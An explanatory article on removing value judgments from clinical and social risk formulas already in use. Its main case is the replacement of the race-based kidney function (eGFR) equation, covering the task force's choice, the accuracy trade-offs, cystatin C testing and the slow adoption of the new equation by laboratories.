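# How institutions withdraw a value judgment from a model already in wide use

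## How a formula comes to hold a value judgment, and what withdrawing it involves

A prediction formula turns a few recorded facts about a person, such as age, a blood result or last year's hospital bills, into a number, which may be a risk, a score or an estimate of how well an organ works. Hospitals, courts, insurers and benefit offices then act on the number. Most of the formula comes from measurement, but somebody had to decide what the number should stand for, which facts it should use, and how high it must be before anyone acts on it. These choices are value judgments, meaning that data alone cannot settle them.

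Institutions sometimes reverse such a choice. American medicine recently removed race from the equation that estimates kidney function and from the reference values for lung function, in both cases after years of routine use. Reversing a choice is different from designing a good formula because the old numbers are already in people's records and other decisions depend on them.

### A few percent at the cut-off

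Suppose a hospital has a limited number of places in a home-visit program and wants to give them to patients who are likely to be readmitted within a year. It uses this (invented) formula:

risk in % = 0.2 × age + 3 × admissions in the past year

The 0.2 and the 3 are coefficients, fixed numbers that each set how much one input changes the result. The hospital offers a place to anyone who scores 20% or above, and that cut-off is the threshold. A woman of 70 with two admissions scores 14 + 6 = 20, so a nurse visits her.

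The hospital's statisticians notice that patients from outlying villages come back slightly less often than the formula predicts, so they add a coefficient that multiplies villagers' scores by 0.96. If the woman lives in a village, her score drops to 19.2% and the visits stop, though her health has not changed. This is reclassification, a change in a person's diagnosis, grade or eligibility caused only by a change of formula. A villager at 30% falls to 28.8% and keeps the visits. Only villagers between 20% and about 20.8% lose them, so a small coefficient can look harmless on average and still determine whether people near the threshold get visits.

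The 0.96 may also be accurate. Villagers may be healthier, or they may put off going to the hospital because it is forty miles away. The readmission counts look the same either way, and no regression can determine whether the hospital should use them to ration nurses.

### Inputs and thresholds

UTICalc is a real example almost as simple as the invented one. It estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Children that young can't produce a urine sample on request, so doctors who want one promptly use a catheter, which is unpleasant. The 2018 version took five yes-or-no inputs, including whether the child was Black, and recommended using a catheter if the predicted risk was 2% or more. In 2022 its developers replaced race with past infections and how long the fever had lasted.

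In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions. Among 112 Black children, switching to the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed one for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 and removed 35. About a quarter of the recommendations changed, but the overall catheterization rate hardly did.

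Whether this was an improvement depends on the measure. The gap between Black and other children in how many true infections the calculator catches narrowed significantly. But when Anderson and colleagues assigned values to what happens afterwards (catheters, antibiotics, infections that persist), the average value of the decisions was practically identical, 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after. The gap between the groups on this second measure also shrank, though not significantly, and a sample of a few hundred children is too small to rule out much. The values were based on dollar costs, which is also a judgment about what matters in a sick baby's care.

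A threshold also contains a value judgment, though this is less obvious than with a race input because a threshold usually applies to everyone alike. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain that where treatment is not scarce, the threshold should be the risk at which the expected costs of acting equal the expected benefits. In the simplest version, treating someone who would have fallen ill brings a benefit B, and treating someone who would have stayed well imposes a burden C. The break-even risk is then C / (B + C). Setting the threshold at 10% therefore implies that B is nine times C, and setting it at 5% implies that B is nineteen times C.

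Actual cut-offs for cholesterol treatment differ by about that much. *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, recommends treatment at a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, reports that the 2026 American guideline recommends it at 5% and calls it reasonable from 3%. The two countries use different calculators, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. Still, setting either cut-off requires a judgment about how a daily pill weighs against a heart attack, which a dataset alone can't provide.

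The American guideline changed its formula and its threshold at once, with opposite effects on how many adults qualify for statins, the standard cholesterol drugs. The old risk equations had separate versions by race. The new ones omit race and give estimates roughly 40–50% lower. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) calculated how each change affected the number of adults who take statins or qualify for them. Switching equations while keeping the old 7.5% cut-off would have removed 10.4 million people. Lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back 7.4 million. At the looser level, where treatment is merely reasonable and a high thirty-year risk also counts, the new guideline adds 20.8 million. The published rationale for the 3% cut-off, in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), includes trial evidence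 that statins do more good than harm from about that risk upward. It also includes the fact that this cut-off makes about as many adults eligible as the old 5% one did, which is a reason of continuity, not a medical one.

With the new equations, which leave out race, and a 5% cut-off, the share of Black adults taking or qualifying for statins fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for adults overall. Diao and colleagues think the likely reason is the loss of the race coefficient, which had assigned Black adults a higher baseline risk. The result worries them because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans. Coots and colleagues, who wrote about the switch of equations before the new cut-offs existed, were less concerned. They point out that the old equations overestimated risk in every group, and that people whose recommendation changes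 are usually close to the treatment threshold, where the net benefit of treatment is small.

### The Obermeyer study: when the target is the problem

A value judgment can also lie in the quantity that developers train a model to predict, and such a model can treat groups differently even without race as an input. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra support from nurses and care coordinators. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this algorithm. Healthcare Dive reported that the study covered nearly 50,000 patients of one large teaching hospital, and that programs of this type included as many as 200 million people at the time.

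*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, reprints the core of the paper. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile were enrolled in the program automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctors to be considered for it.

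The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the program was for people with complex illness, and Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they got less care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the threshold for automatic entry. The researchers simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic entrants rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

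Cost was a reasonable target. Billing records are complete, such programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms. Moving away from cost also means missing some of the most expensive patients. When the researchers trained several models of their own, the top 3% of patients picked by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for one of the alternatives. A hospital that wants to cut its spending should therefore train on a different target from one that wants to reach its sickest patients, and a hospital can't determine from claims data which of these goals it ought to have.

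The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at equal scores. Working with the researchers, it then kept the model's inputs but replaced its target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The original model did not use race as an input, so a rule against race inputs would not have changed it.

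### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Even a model with a sensible target can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different mistakes about them. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, became a well-known example in 2016. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that the news site ProPublica found COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. But among people who did not reoffend, it had marked Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white defendants. It was also true that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

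A worked example in lecture notes from the University of Toronto has the same structure. Converted into counts per 100 people, it looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 52 | 45 |
| Flagged as risky | 60 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly | 12 | 10 |
| Missed | 4 | 5 |
| All mistakes | 16 | 15 |
| Flags that prove right | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless people flagged | 12 of 48 (25%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

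A flag is equally trustworthy in both groups and total error is nearly the same, yet a harmless person in group A runs a clearly higher risk of a false flag. The cause is arithmetic. Let b be the share of a group who will reoffend, s the share of those whom the tool catches, and v the share of flags that prove right. From the definitions alone,

share of harmless people flagged = s × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

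If s and v are the same in two groups but b differs, the left-hand side must differ too, unless v is 1 and the tool never raises a false alarm. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved the corresponding result for risk scores in general in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Better data can reduce errors, but it can't make both kinds of equality hold together unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

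So somebody has to choose, and the usual maxim, treat like cases alike, doesn't settle the choice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it supports either side. Two people can be alike because they have the same score, in which case the score should mean the same for both, or because neither will reoffend, in which case they should run the same risk of a false flag.

Coots and colleagues reject the terms of this argument and say designers should consider what happens to people instead of equalizing error rates. In their lung cancer example, screening does more good than harm once a person's risk reaches about 2%. To miss the same share of cancers in every group, doctors would have to screen Hispanic people from a risk of 1.1% and Black people only from 2.3%. Some Hispanic patients would then get scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black patients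 would go without scans that would help them. This is a good argument against equal error rates as a goal in themselves, but it doesn't remove the value judgment, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give a false alarm, a biopsy and a year of life.

### What withdrawal involves

Taking a value judgment out of a formula already in use means choosing a replacement, adopting it everywhere the old formula is used, and correcting past decisions that relied on the old formula. Different people usually do these three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

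An expert committee can choose an excellent replacement formula that half the country's laboratories never install. Installation is hard partly because no one keeps a full, consistent list of where the old formulas are, and responsibility for them is split among clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and insurers. The California Health Care Foundation describes a "long tail" of lesser-known race-based tools in California's electronic records, vendor software, laboratory ranges and departmental protocols. A software update can also put a poor replacement into every hospital overnight.

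Even if both tasks go perfectly, the woman in the village won't get back the visits she missed. If the hospital deletes the 0.96 today, she may qualify at her next assessment. This is a forward-only change, which applies to new decisions and leaves old ones as they are. Obermeyer and colleagues planned a change of this type, since they aimed to put the new target into a future round of the algorithm's development.

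Repairing past decisions means finding the people whom the old rule disadvantaged and giving back some of what they lost. This can begin before anyone has agreed on the best new formula, because people need to agree only that the old one did harm. Even with a better formula, an institution needs the old inputs to recalculate who would have qualified and when, and it must still be able to return something. The hospital could move the woman to the front of the line for the next free place, but it could not give her the two years of nursing visits she had missed.

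## Taking race out of the kidney function equation

In 2020 and 2021 a task force from two American kidney organizations spent about ten months choosing a replacement for the equation that estimates kidney function. It considered 26 options, and none was accurate for everybody. The race term had made the old equation more accurate in the studies used to develop it, so removing the term also meant deciding which patients would get less accurate estimates.

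### From creatinine to eGFR

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. Doctors report it in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size (shortened here to mL/min). Lower values mean worse kidney function, and a value that stays below 60 means chronic kidney disease.

Measuring GFR directly is laborious. Staff infuse a chemical such as iothalamate into the blood and track how fast the kidneys clear it into the urine. Researchers check estimates against the result, called measured GFR, but few patients ever have the test.

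Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Its level also depends on how much the body makes, so a bodybuilder with healthy kidneys can have more of it than a frail patient with failing ones. Equations therefore include facts that roughly track creatinine production, such as age and sex. The result is called the estimated GFR, or eGFR.

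Doctors use eGFR to diagnose kidney disease, set drug doses, and decide who can safely have a scan with contrast dye and who should see a specialist. In the United States, a patient with an eGFR of 20 or lower can start building up waiting time for a transplant.

### Where the race term came from

The Cockcroft-Gault equation of 1976 had no race term, but its developers had studied only 249 White men. *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, the task force's 2021 interim report by Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, says that a national health survey later found higher average creatinine in Black adults than in White adults, and that researchers also found this difference among people with the same measured GFR. Lower kidney function therefore could not fully explain the difference, and a formula that ignored race would underestimate the kidney function of Black patients.

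In 1999 researchers in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study tested 16 possible predictors of measured GFR and kept race as one of them. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the study had 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black, and one of its equations multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.180. In the shorter version that laboratories later used, the multiplier was 1.212. Many in the field saw this as an advance because it included a high-risk group in kidney research.

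Delgado and colleagues describe the race recorded in the study as self-identified, but *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* says study personnel assigned it without explicit criteria, "probably by examination of skin color".

The next equation rested on much more data. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a federally funded research group, pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, nearly a third of them Black. It fitted the logarithm of measured GFR to creatinine, age, sex and race. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so race again became a multiplier, now 1.159. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the federal institute for kidney disease, has the whole equation:

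eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is creatinine in mg/dL, and κ is a reference level, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. One of the two creatinine terms always equals 1, so eGFR falls gently as creatinine rises toward the reference level and steeply above it.

The developers had good evidence that the difference existed but much weaker evidence about its cause. Pierre, Greene and colleagues recall in *Refitting Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations to Find A Fit For All* that researchers at the time supposed age, sex and race were all related to muscle mass or diet. Their co-author Andrew Levey led the work on both equations. If race had been standing in for muscle, adding height and weight should have improved the estimates, but it did not. That is only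 a rough test, since weight is a poor measure of muscle. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, describes a better test by Hsu and colleagues, who adjusted for various other influences on creatinine and found that leaving out race still produced systematic errors.

Other studies linked creatinine to the proportion of a person's African ancestry, but none had checked whether ancestry was related to measured GFR. The task force concluded that the reasons for the difference "are not understood".

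### One patient, several answers

The 2021 equation that replaced the old one has the same form without the race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and κ is unchanged. The collaboration refitted the whole equation to the 2009 data without race, so the other coefficients changed too.

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL has four times the reference level, so the "min" term equals 1 and does not affect the result.

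- 2009, not Black: 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.680 = 17.9
- 2009, Black: 17.9 × 1.159 = 20.8
- 2021, everyone: 142 × 4^(−1.200) × 0.9938^55 = 142 × 0.189 × 0.710 = 19.1

With the 2009 equation he was above 20 if his record listed him as Black and below it if not. With the 2021 equation he is below 20 either way. (The MDRD equation would have given him 21.4 or 17.7.)

Under the 2009 equation, a Black man of 55 reached the cut-off for waiting time, an eGFR of 20, when his creatinine rose to about 3.72, and any other man of that age reached it at 3.29. The 2021 equation puts the point at 3.47 for both, so some patients who are not Black no longer qualify. A white man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.4 had an eGFR of 19.2 under the old equation and has 20.5 under the new one, which is above the cut-off.

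Nothing in this arithmetic shows how well either man's kidneys work. Only a measured GFR could do that.

### How the organizations chose

Medical students, residents and other trainees "spearheaded the call to action", according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). They and other critics argued that the equation's race term made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed their diagnosis, referral to a specialist and placement on the transplant list.

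Individual hospitals acted first. Titus (2021), reporting for a pathologists' magazine, describes two. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston dropped the race term in 2017 and was probably the first hospital to do so. Zuckerberg San Francisco General kept both values but relabeled the value for Black patients "high muscle mass" and the other "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, said that a small group had lobbied the laboratory without others knowing, and that the new labels "stereotyped ethnic groups even more". The relabeling also put an unproven explanation on lab reports.

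By 2020 a patient's eGFR could depend on which hospital drew the blood. That July the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force. Powe and the nephrologist Cynthia Delgado chaired it, and its members included patients. The task force heard from 97 experts in private sessions and about 450 other people in open ones.

In its interim report, the members wrote down thirty points they agreed on and marked each sentence as evidence or as a value, which is rare in medical guidance. The evidence includes the finding that Black Americans have higher creatinine at the same measured GFR, and the values include the principle that an equation should not be more biased or less accurate for one race than for another.

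The task force then listed 26 options. Hospitals could keep the race term, with or without a new label. They could ignore it and give everyone the non-Black value, or give everyone the Black value. They could use one blended multiplier, weighted by the percentage of African Americans in the population they served. Other options included existing equations without race, unfinished refitted equations, equations based on other blood markers, and combinations in which a second test confirms the first.

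Of twelve approaches that left race out, seven came from study populations with no Black participants. Leaving race out of an equation doesn't make it work for Black patients if none were studied. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists what the task force weighed besides accuracy: the availability of the test, ease of implementation, the diversity of the study population, the consequences for care and research, and patients' concerns.

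Giving everyone the non-Black value was the simplest option, and most reforming hospitals had already taken it. The task force rejected it because the old equation's other coefficients depended on the race term. Without that term, they described the relation between creatinine and GFR in participants who weren't Black. Deleting the multiplier therefore gave Black patients what Powe called "mostly the white value", and the share of Black participants whom the equation put in the right stage of kidney disease fell from 63% to 59%.

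In September 2021 the task force recommended immediate use of the refitted equation, more testing with a second marker called cystatin C, and research into better markers. The collaboration published the new equation the same day. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), the task force's final report, called for nationwide adoption. Powe and Lesley Inker of Tufts Medical Center, who led the refitting, belonged to both the task force and the collaboration. This overlap doesn't discredit the choice, but it meant that some task force members were judging their own work.

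### Who has the error now

Inker's team tested the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from twelve studies it had not used in the fitting. The table shows the median error in mL/min, the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR, and the share that fell in the right stage of kidney disease.

| Equation | Group | Median error | Within 30% | Right stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | Black | 3.7 too high | 85.1% | 63.2% |
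| | Other | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | Black | 7.1 too low | 86.4% | 59.2% |
| | Other | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2021, refitted | Black | 3.6 too low | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| | Other | 3.9 too high | 86.5% | 66.7% |

Refitting the equation without race raised everyone's estimates. This halved the error that deleting the race term would have caused for Black patients, but people who weren't Black went from almost no bias to an overestimate of 3.9. The median error for Black participants is about as large as it was with the 2009 equation, but it is now an underestimate rather than an overestimate.

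The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6, and it is just as wide with the refit as with simple deletion. Better fitting would not have closed it, because Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average at the same age, sex and creatinine, and an equation that uses only those three variables has to give both groups the same estimate. That estimate can be moved closer to one group's average, but the distance between the averages stays the same. Researchers have since tried random forests and other machine-learning methods on creatinine, with only slight improvements.

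The share of the error that falls on each group depends on who was in the data. Black people made up 31.5% of the participants behind the 2021 creatinine equation but only about 13% of the US population. When the collaboration varied that percentage from 0 to 100%, the bias in each group changed but the gap between the groups stayed the same. A sample that matched the population would have produced an equation closer to the non-Black average and so put more of the error on Black patients. No statistical test can determine which weighting is right, and the 2021 equation's weighting came from the mix of people in ten older studies.

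European laboratories had the same figures but chose the option the American task force rejected. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, their federation still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population. If the American figures hold in Europe, this keeps the estimates accurate for the majority and leaves Black patients with nearly all of the error. It is unclear whether they do hold, and *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* notes the same uncertainty about the race term outside the United States in general.

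The new equation looks fairer than the old one on another measure, the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR. Under the old equation, that share was 4.4 percentage points lower for Black participants than for other participants. The gap has almost disappeared, partly because the share for other participants fell by three points. As with the UTICalc calculator for infant infections, whether the groups have become more equal depends on the measure used.

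The exact numbers should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the twelve studies had not all measured GFR in the same way. When the collaboration adjusted for this, the 2009 equation was unbiased for Black participants and gave estimates that were too low for the others. The gap between the groups stayed the same, so it is better established than either group's own error. Second, only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about people with healthy or mildly damaged kidneys, but very little about Black patients close to the transplant cut-off.

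Errors in individual estimates are also much larger than the differences between equations. If the estimate for the man with an eGFR of 19.1 is within 30% of his measured GFR, the measured value could be anywhere from about 14.7 to 27.3, and roughly one estimate in eight is off by more than 30%. "Honestly, none of these numbers are actually very good," Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Beth Israel Deaconess, told Titus. A small bias can still do harm despite this scatter, because it moves a whole group in one direction, while random errors push some patients over a cut-off and hold others back.

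The collaboration projected that this change would raise the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 to 5.18 million and lower the number of other adults from 25.2 to 22.0 million. Most of the people reclassified have mild or moderate disease.

### The dispute over accuracy

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation already treated people equally, because two patients with the same measured GFR got the same treatment recommendation whether or not they were Black. Williams considers the equation without race unequal because it makes a Black patient's kidneys look worse than a white patient's when they work equally well. Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis, well above the collaboration's figure of about three million.

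The validation results partly support this. The gap between the groups was less than half as wide with the race term as without it, but it wasn't zero. The old equation overestimated kidney function more in Black participants, and overestimates hide disease.

Powe had raised a more practical worry in a 2020 commentary, before the task force reported. A lower eGFR gets a patient to a specialist sooner, but it can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold some drugs, including the diabetes drug metformin, some blood thinners and some chemotherapy. A Black patient whose estimate is too low may get less treatment than their kidneys could handle. The low estimate can also disqualify a healthy person from donating a kidney to a relative, or a patient from entering a drug trial. For white patients, the new equation creates the opposite danger, a dose that is too high for their kidneys. Chemotherapy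 is hard to dose with any equation because developers typically left cancer patients out of their studies, as *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes.

Pierre and colleagues accept that the race term made the estimates more accurate on average and that the refit is less accurate in both groups, but they still oppose the term. They argue that race is a social category that lumps together people of very different ancestry and circumstances, and that building it into a formula teaches doctors to think of it as biology. If poverty or poor care affects creatinine, researchers should measure those things directly. The term also has a practical problem, because somebody has to decide which value applies to a patient with one Black parent. For this man of 55, the decision changes his eGFR by almost three points.

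Age and sex are group averages too, and Pierre and colleagues concede part of this objection. They note that the sex term causes trouble for transgender patients, whose hormones alter their muscle mass, and that it may sometimes do more harm than its accuracy is worth. They still treat race differently because sex is biological and race has a history as an instrument of oppression. That is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy in order to drop race, but it doesn't establish how much loss is acceptable, and the refit is defensible only because the loss was modest.

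They also cite a systematic review by a laboratory-medicine task force that found no evidence to support using race in the equation. That finding is hard to reconcile with their own account of the 2009 equation or with the results of Hsu and colleagues, and the case against the race term is stronger without it.

The race term may also have harmed Black patients. Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans, and at younger ages, so an equation that overestimates their kidney function risks delaying care for the group in which delay is most dangerous. Yet Delgado and colleagues found no conclusive proof that the term had caused the disparities in kidney care. Late referrals and fewer transplants for Black patients were documented before laboratories routinely reported eGFR, though the term could still have made these disparities worse.

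Beth Israel Deaconess provides some evidence of this. Until it dropped the race term, the hospital put 26% of its Black patients on the transplant list before they started dialysis, compared with 70% of its white patients. Afterwards the share for Black patients rose steadily. This is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and staff who cared enough to change the equation may have changed other habits too. Regardless of any such changes, nine patients qualified for the list when the race term would still have kept them off it, and they gained an average of 476 days of waiting time.

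Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for decisions in which the same error has opposite effects. If an estimate has to be wrong, a patient waiting for a transplant is better off with one that is too low, while a patient who needs a full dose of chemotherapy may be better off with one that is too high. No single equation can favor both patients, but one option on the task force's list avoided this problem by following the first estimate with a different test when a particular decision called for it.

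### A second blood test

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood. Its level varies less with age, sex and race than creatinine does, and the 2012 equation that uses it never had a race term. In the validation data, that equation's estimates were almost unbiased in both groups, at 0.1 mL/min too high for Black participants and 0.7 too low for the others. For individual patients, they were no more accurate than estimates from creatinine. Researchers understand even less about what affects cystatin C besides kidney function, and laboratories' results for it vary more.

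Using both markers together works better, because their errors partly cancel out. The older combined equation had a race term of 1.08, about half the size of the one for creatinine alone. The collaboration refitted this equation without race as well and got these results, shown beside the two creatinine equations:

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, other | Gap | Within 30%, Black / other |
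|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine 2021, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Both markers 2021, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

With a second blood test, an equation without race is about as even between Black people and everyone else as the old creatinine equation was with race, and it is more accurate for both groups. Its estimates are still somewhat too high for people who aren't Black, but anyone who has the extra test can get most of what both sides wanted.

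In 2020 Medicare paid $18.52 for a cystatin C test and $5.12 for a creatinine test. American laboratories run more than 250 million creatinine tests a year, and adding cystatin C to all of them would cost about $4.6 billion at that price, mostly to test people with healthy kidneys. The task force therefore recommended cystatin C mainly as a confirmatory test for adults who have kidney disease or are at risk of it. Inker gives the example of a patient with an eGFR of about 50 and no other sign of disease, for whom the second test can confirm or rule out kidney disease. A man whose eGFR is within a point of the transplant cut-off has at least as good a reason to get the test. When the recommendation came out, only about 2% of American laboratories ran the test themselves, and the rest had to send blood samples elsewhere.

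## Getting the new kidney equation into laboratories and prescriptions

The task force asked all American laboratories to adopt the 2021 equation immediately, but it had no authority over them, and many were years behind on earlier updates. In 2019 the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, surveyed 6,200 of them. Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) report in *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI* that 23% used an equation unsuited to modern, standardized creatinine tests. Another 43% used a version of the MDRD equation adapted to those tests, and 34% used the 2009 equation. The adapted version had been available since 2006 and kept the race term, so controversy over race can't explain why nearly a quarter of laboratories still hadn't installed it or its successor by 2019.

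### From a published formula to a lab report

A lab result needs a code before it can be sent between computer systems. The Regenstrief Institute, which maintains the standard codes, normally takes at least six months to issue a new one. The National Kidney Foundation got codes for the new equations within days, by late September 2021, according to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2024), by Charles, Lewis and colleagues, who work at the foundation.

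Each laboratory then had to change its own software. This was fairly simple for those already using the 2009 equation, because only the coefficients differ. Programmers can split the new equation into four simpler formulas, for men and women above and below the reference creatinine level. Miller and colleagues advise testing the program at and just above that level, where a coding mistake is most likely to show. Most laboratories also had to replace the two results on their reports, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, with a single result under a new name.

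Laboratories took longer to get permission to use the new equation than to program it. In *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations* (Bonislawski, 2022), Jonathan Genzen, who chaired the College's clinical chemistry committee, gave several reasons for the delay. Laboratories have to validate the new calculation, and many hospitals want their medical board to approve it and their doctors to understand it first. Large laboratories that test samples for smaller ones also have to give those clients time to change their own systems.

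*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes this process at MultiCare, a health system in Washington State. Venita Schandorf, a nurse practitioner, started with the diversity committee and the laboratory. She then won over the kidney and hormone specialists, the laboratory's leadership and the emergency department, and finally went to several medical executive committees.

More work remained after approval. Stanford Health Care put the new equation into its record system on December 1, 2021, and its hospitals and clinics took about nine months to reach 90% use. Some bedside analyzers calculate eGFR themselves, and hospitals can't easily update them. Schandorf and Mark Loafman, a family doctor at Cook County Health in Chicago, advise clinics with these machines to send blood to a laboratory at least once a year.

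### How many laboratories switched

The College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories again in March 2022, six months after the recommendation. By then 76.9% knew of the new equations and 30.3% had switched, according to Robeznieks in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Of the laboratories that hadn't switched, 21.6% planned to do so before July and 10.7% by the end of the year. More than half had no planned date. The College sent the survey to 6,317 laboratories, and 68% answered. Small laboratories, such as those in doctors' offices, were underrepresented and less likely to have switched, so the national share was probably below 30.3%.

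The share of patients whose results used the new equation rose faster than the share of laboratories using it, because a few companies do much of the testing. Labcorp switched on February 28, 2022, and Quest Diagnostics on July 11, according to slides published by the National Academies. These two companies handle over 40% of American test volume, according to Williams, who opposed the change and considered it rushed. Williams also reports that by late October 2022, the new equation was used in 70% of recent lab reports in a database of 167 million patients run by the records company Epic.

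In March 2023 the College found that about 66% of laboratories had switched to the new equation. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) still cited that national figure three years later. The foundation's survey, begun in January 2025, found that 5 of 38 laboratories (13%) had yet to switch. However, only 42 of the 103 hospital laboratories it contacted replied, and the document says that "many" Michigan hospital laboratories have not switched. In April 2026 the foundation was offering laboratories a template email for announcing the change to doctors (National Kidney Foundation of Michigan, 2026).

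Adoption was still fast for this field, going from no laboratories to two-thirds in eighteen months. In the College's earlier surveys, the share of laboratories using any equation suited to modern creatinine tests had risen from 65% to 76% in two years. Genzen credits the speed partly to the professional bodies all asking for the same thing.

### Who could have required it

| Step | Who controls it | Who could require a change |
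|---|---|---|
| eGFR calculation and report | Each laboratory | Its owner, or an accrediting body |
| Bedside analyzer | Manufacturer | Nobody directly; a hospital can use a laboratory instead |
| Patient's electronic record | Hospital and its software vendor | Hospital management |
| Clinical guideline | Medical societies | Nobody; it is advice |
| Transplant waiting time | OPTN, the national transplant network | OPTN |
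| Drug label | Manufacturer, with approval from the FDA, the federal drug regulator | The FDA, in some circumstances |
| Dose a patient gets | Prescriber and pharmacist | Hospital management |

The College of American Pathologists was well placed to require the new equation, since laboratories want its accreditation, but it chose to urge them to adopt it instead. Its *CAP Recommendations to Aid in Adoption of New eGFR Equation* asks for the switch "as quickly as feasible", but notes that the accreditation rules do not specify an eGFR equation. The rules do require a laboratory to review its calculated results every two years. A laboratory can therefore pass inspection with an outdated formula if its computer applies it correctly.

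Other laboratory bodies also relied on persuasion. Several signed a joint endorsement that the National Kidney Foundation (2022) published in January 2022. In *AACC Testimony Before CLIAC Regarding eGFR Equation*, Jones (2023) spoke to a federal advisory committee on behalf of nearly 7,000 laboratory professionals and urged immediate adoption of the new equation. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule covers decision tools that use race but does not prescribe a kidney equation.

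Organizations with direct control could set a deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs told all its laboratories to switch by April 1, 2022, and most reported doing so. That summer, the OPTN banned race-based formulas for transplant candidates, but the ban applied only to transplant hospitals, not to outside laboratories.

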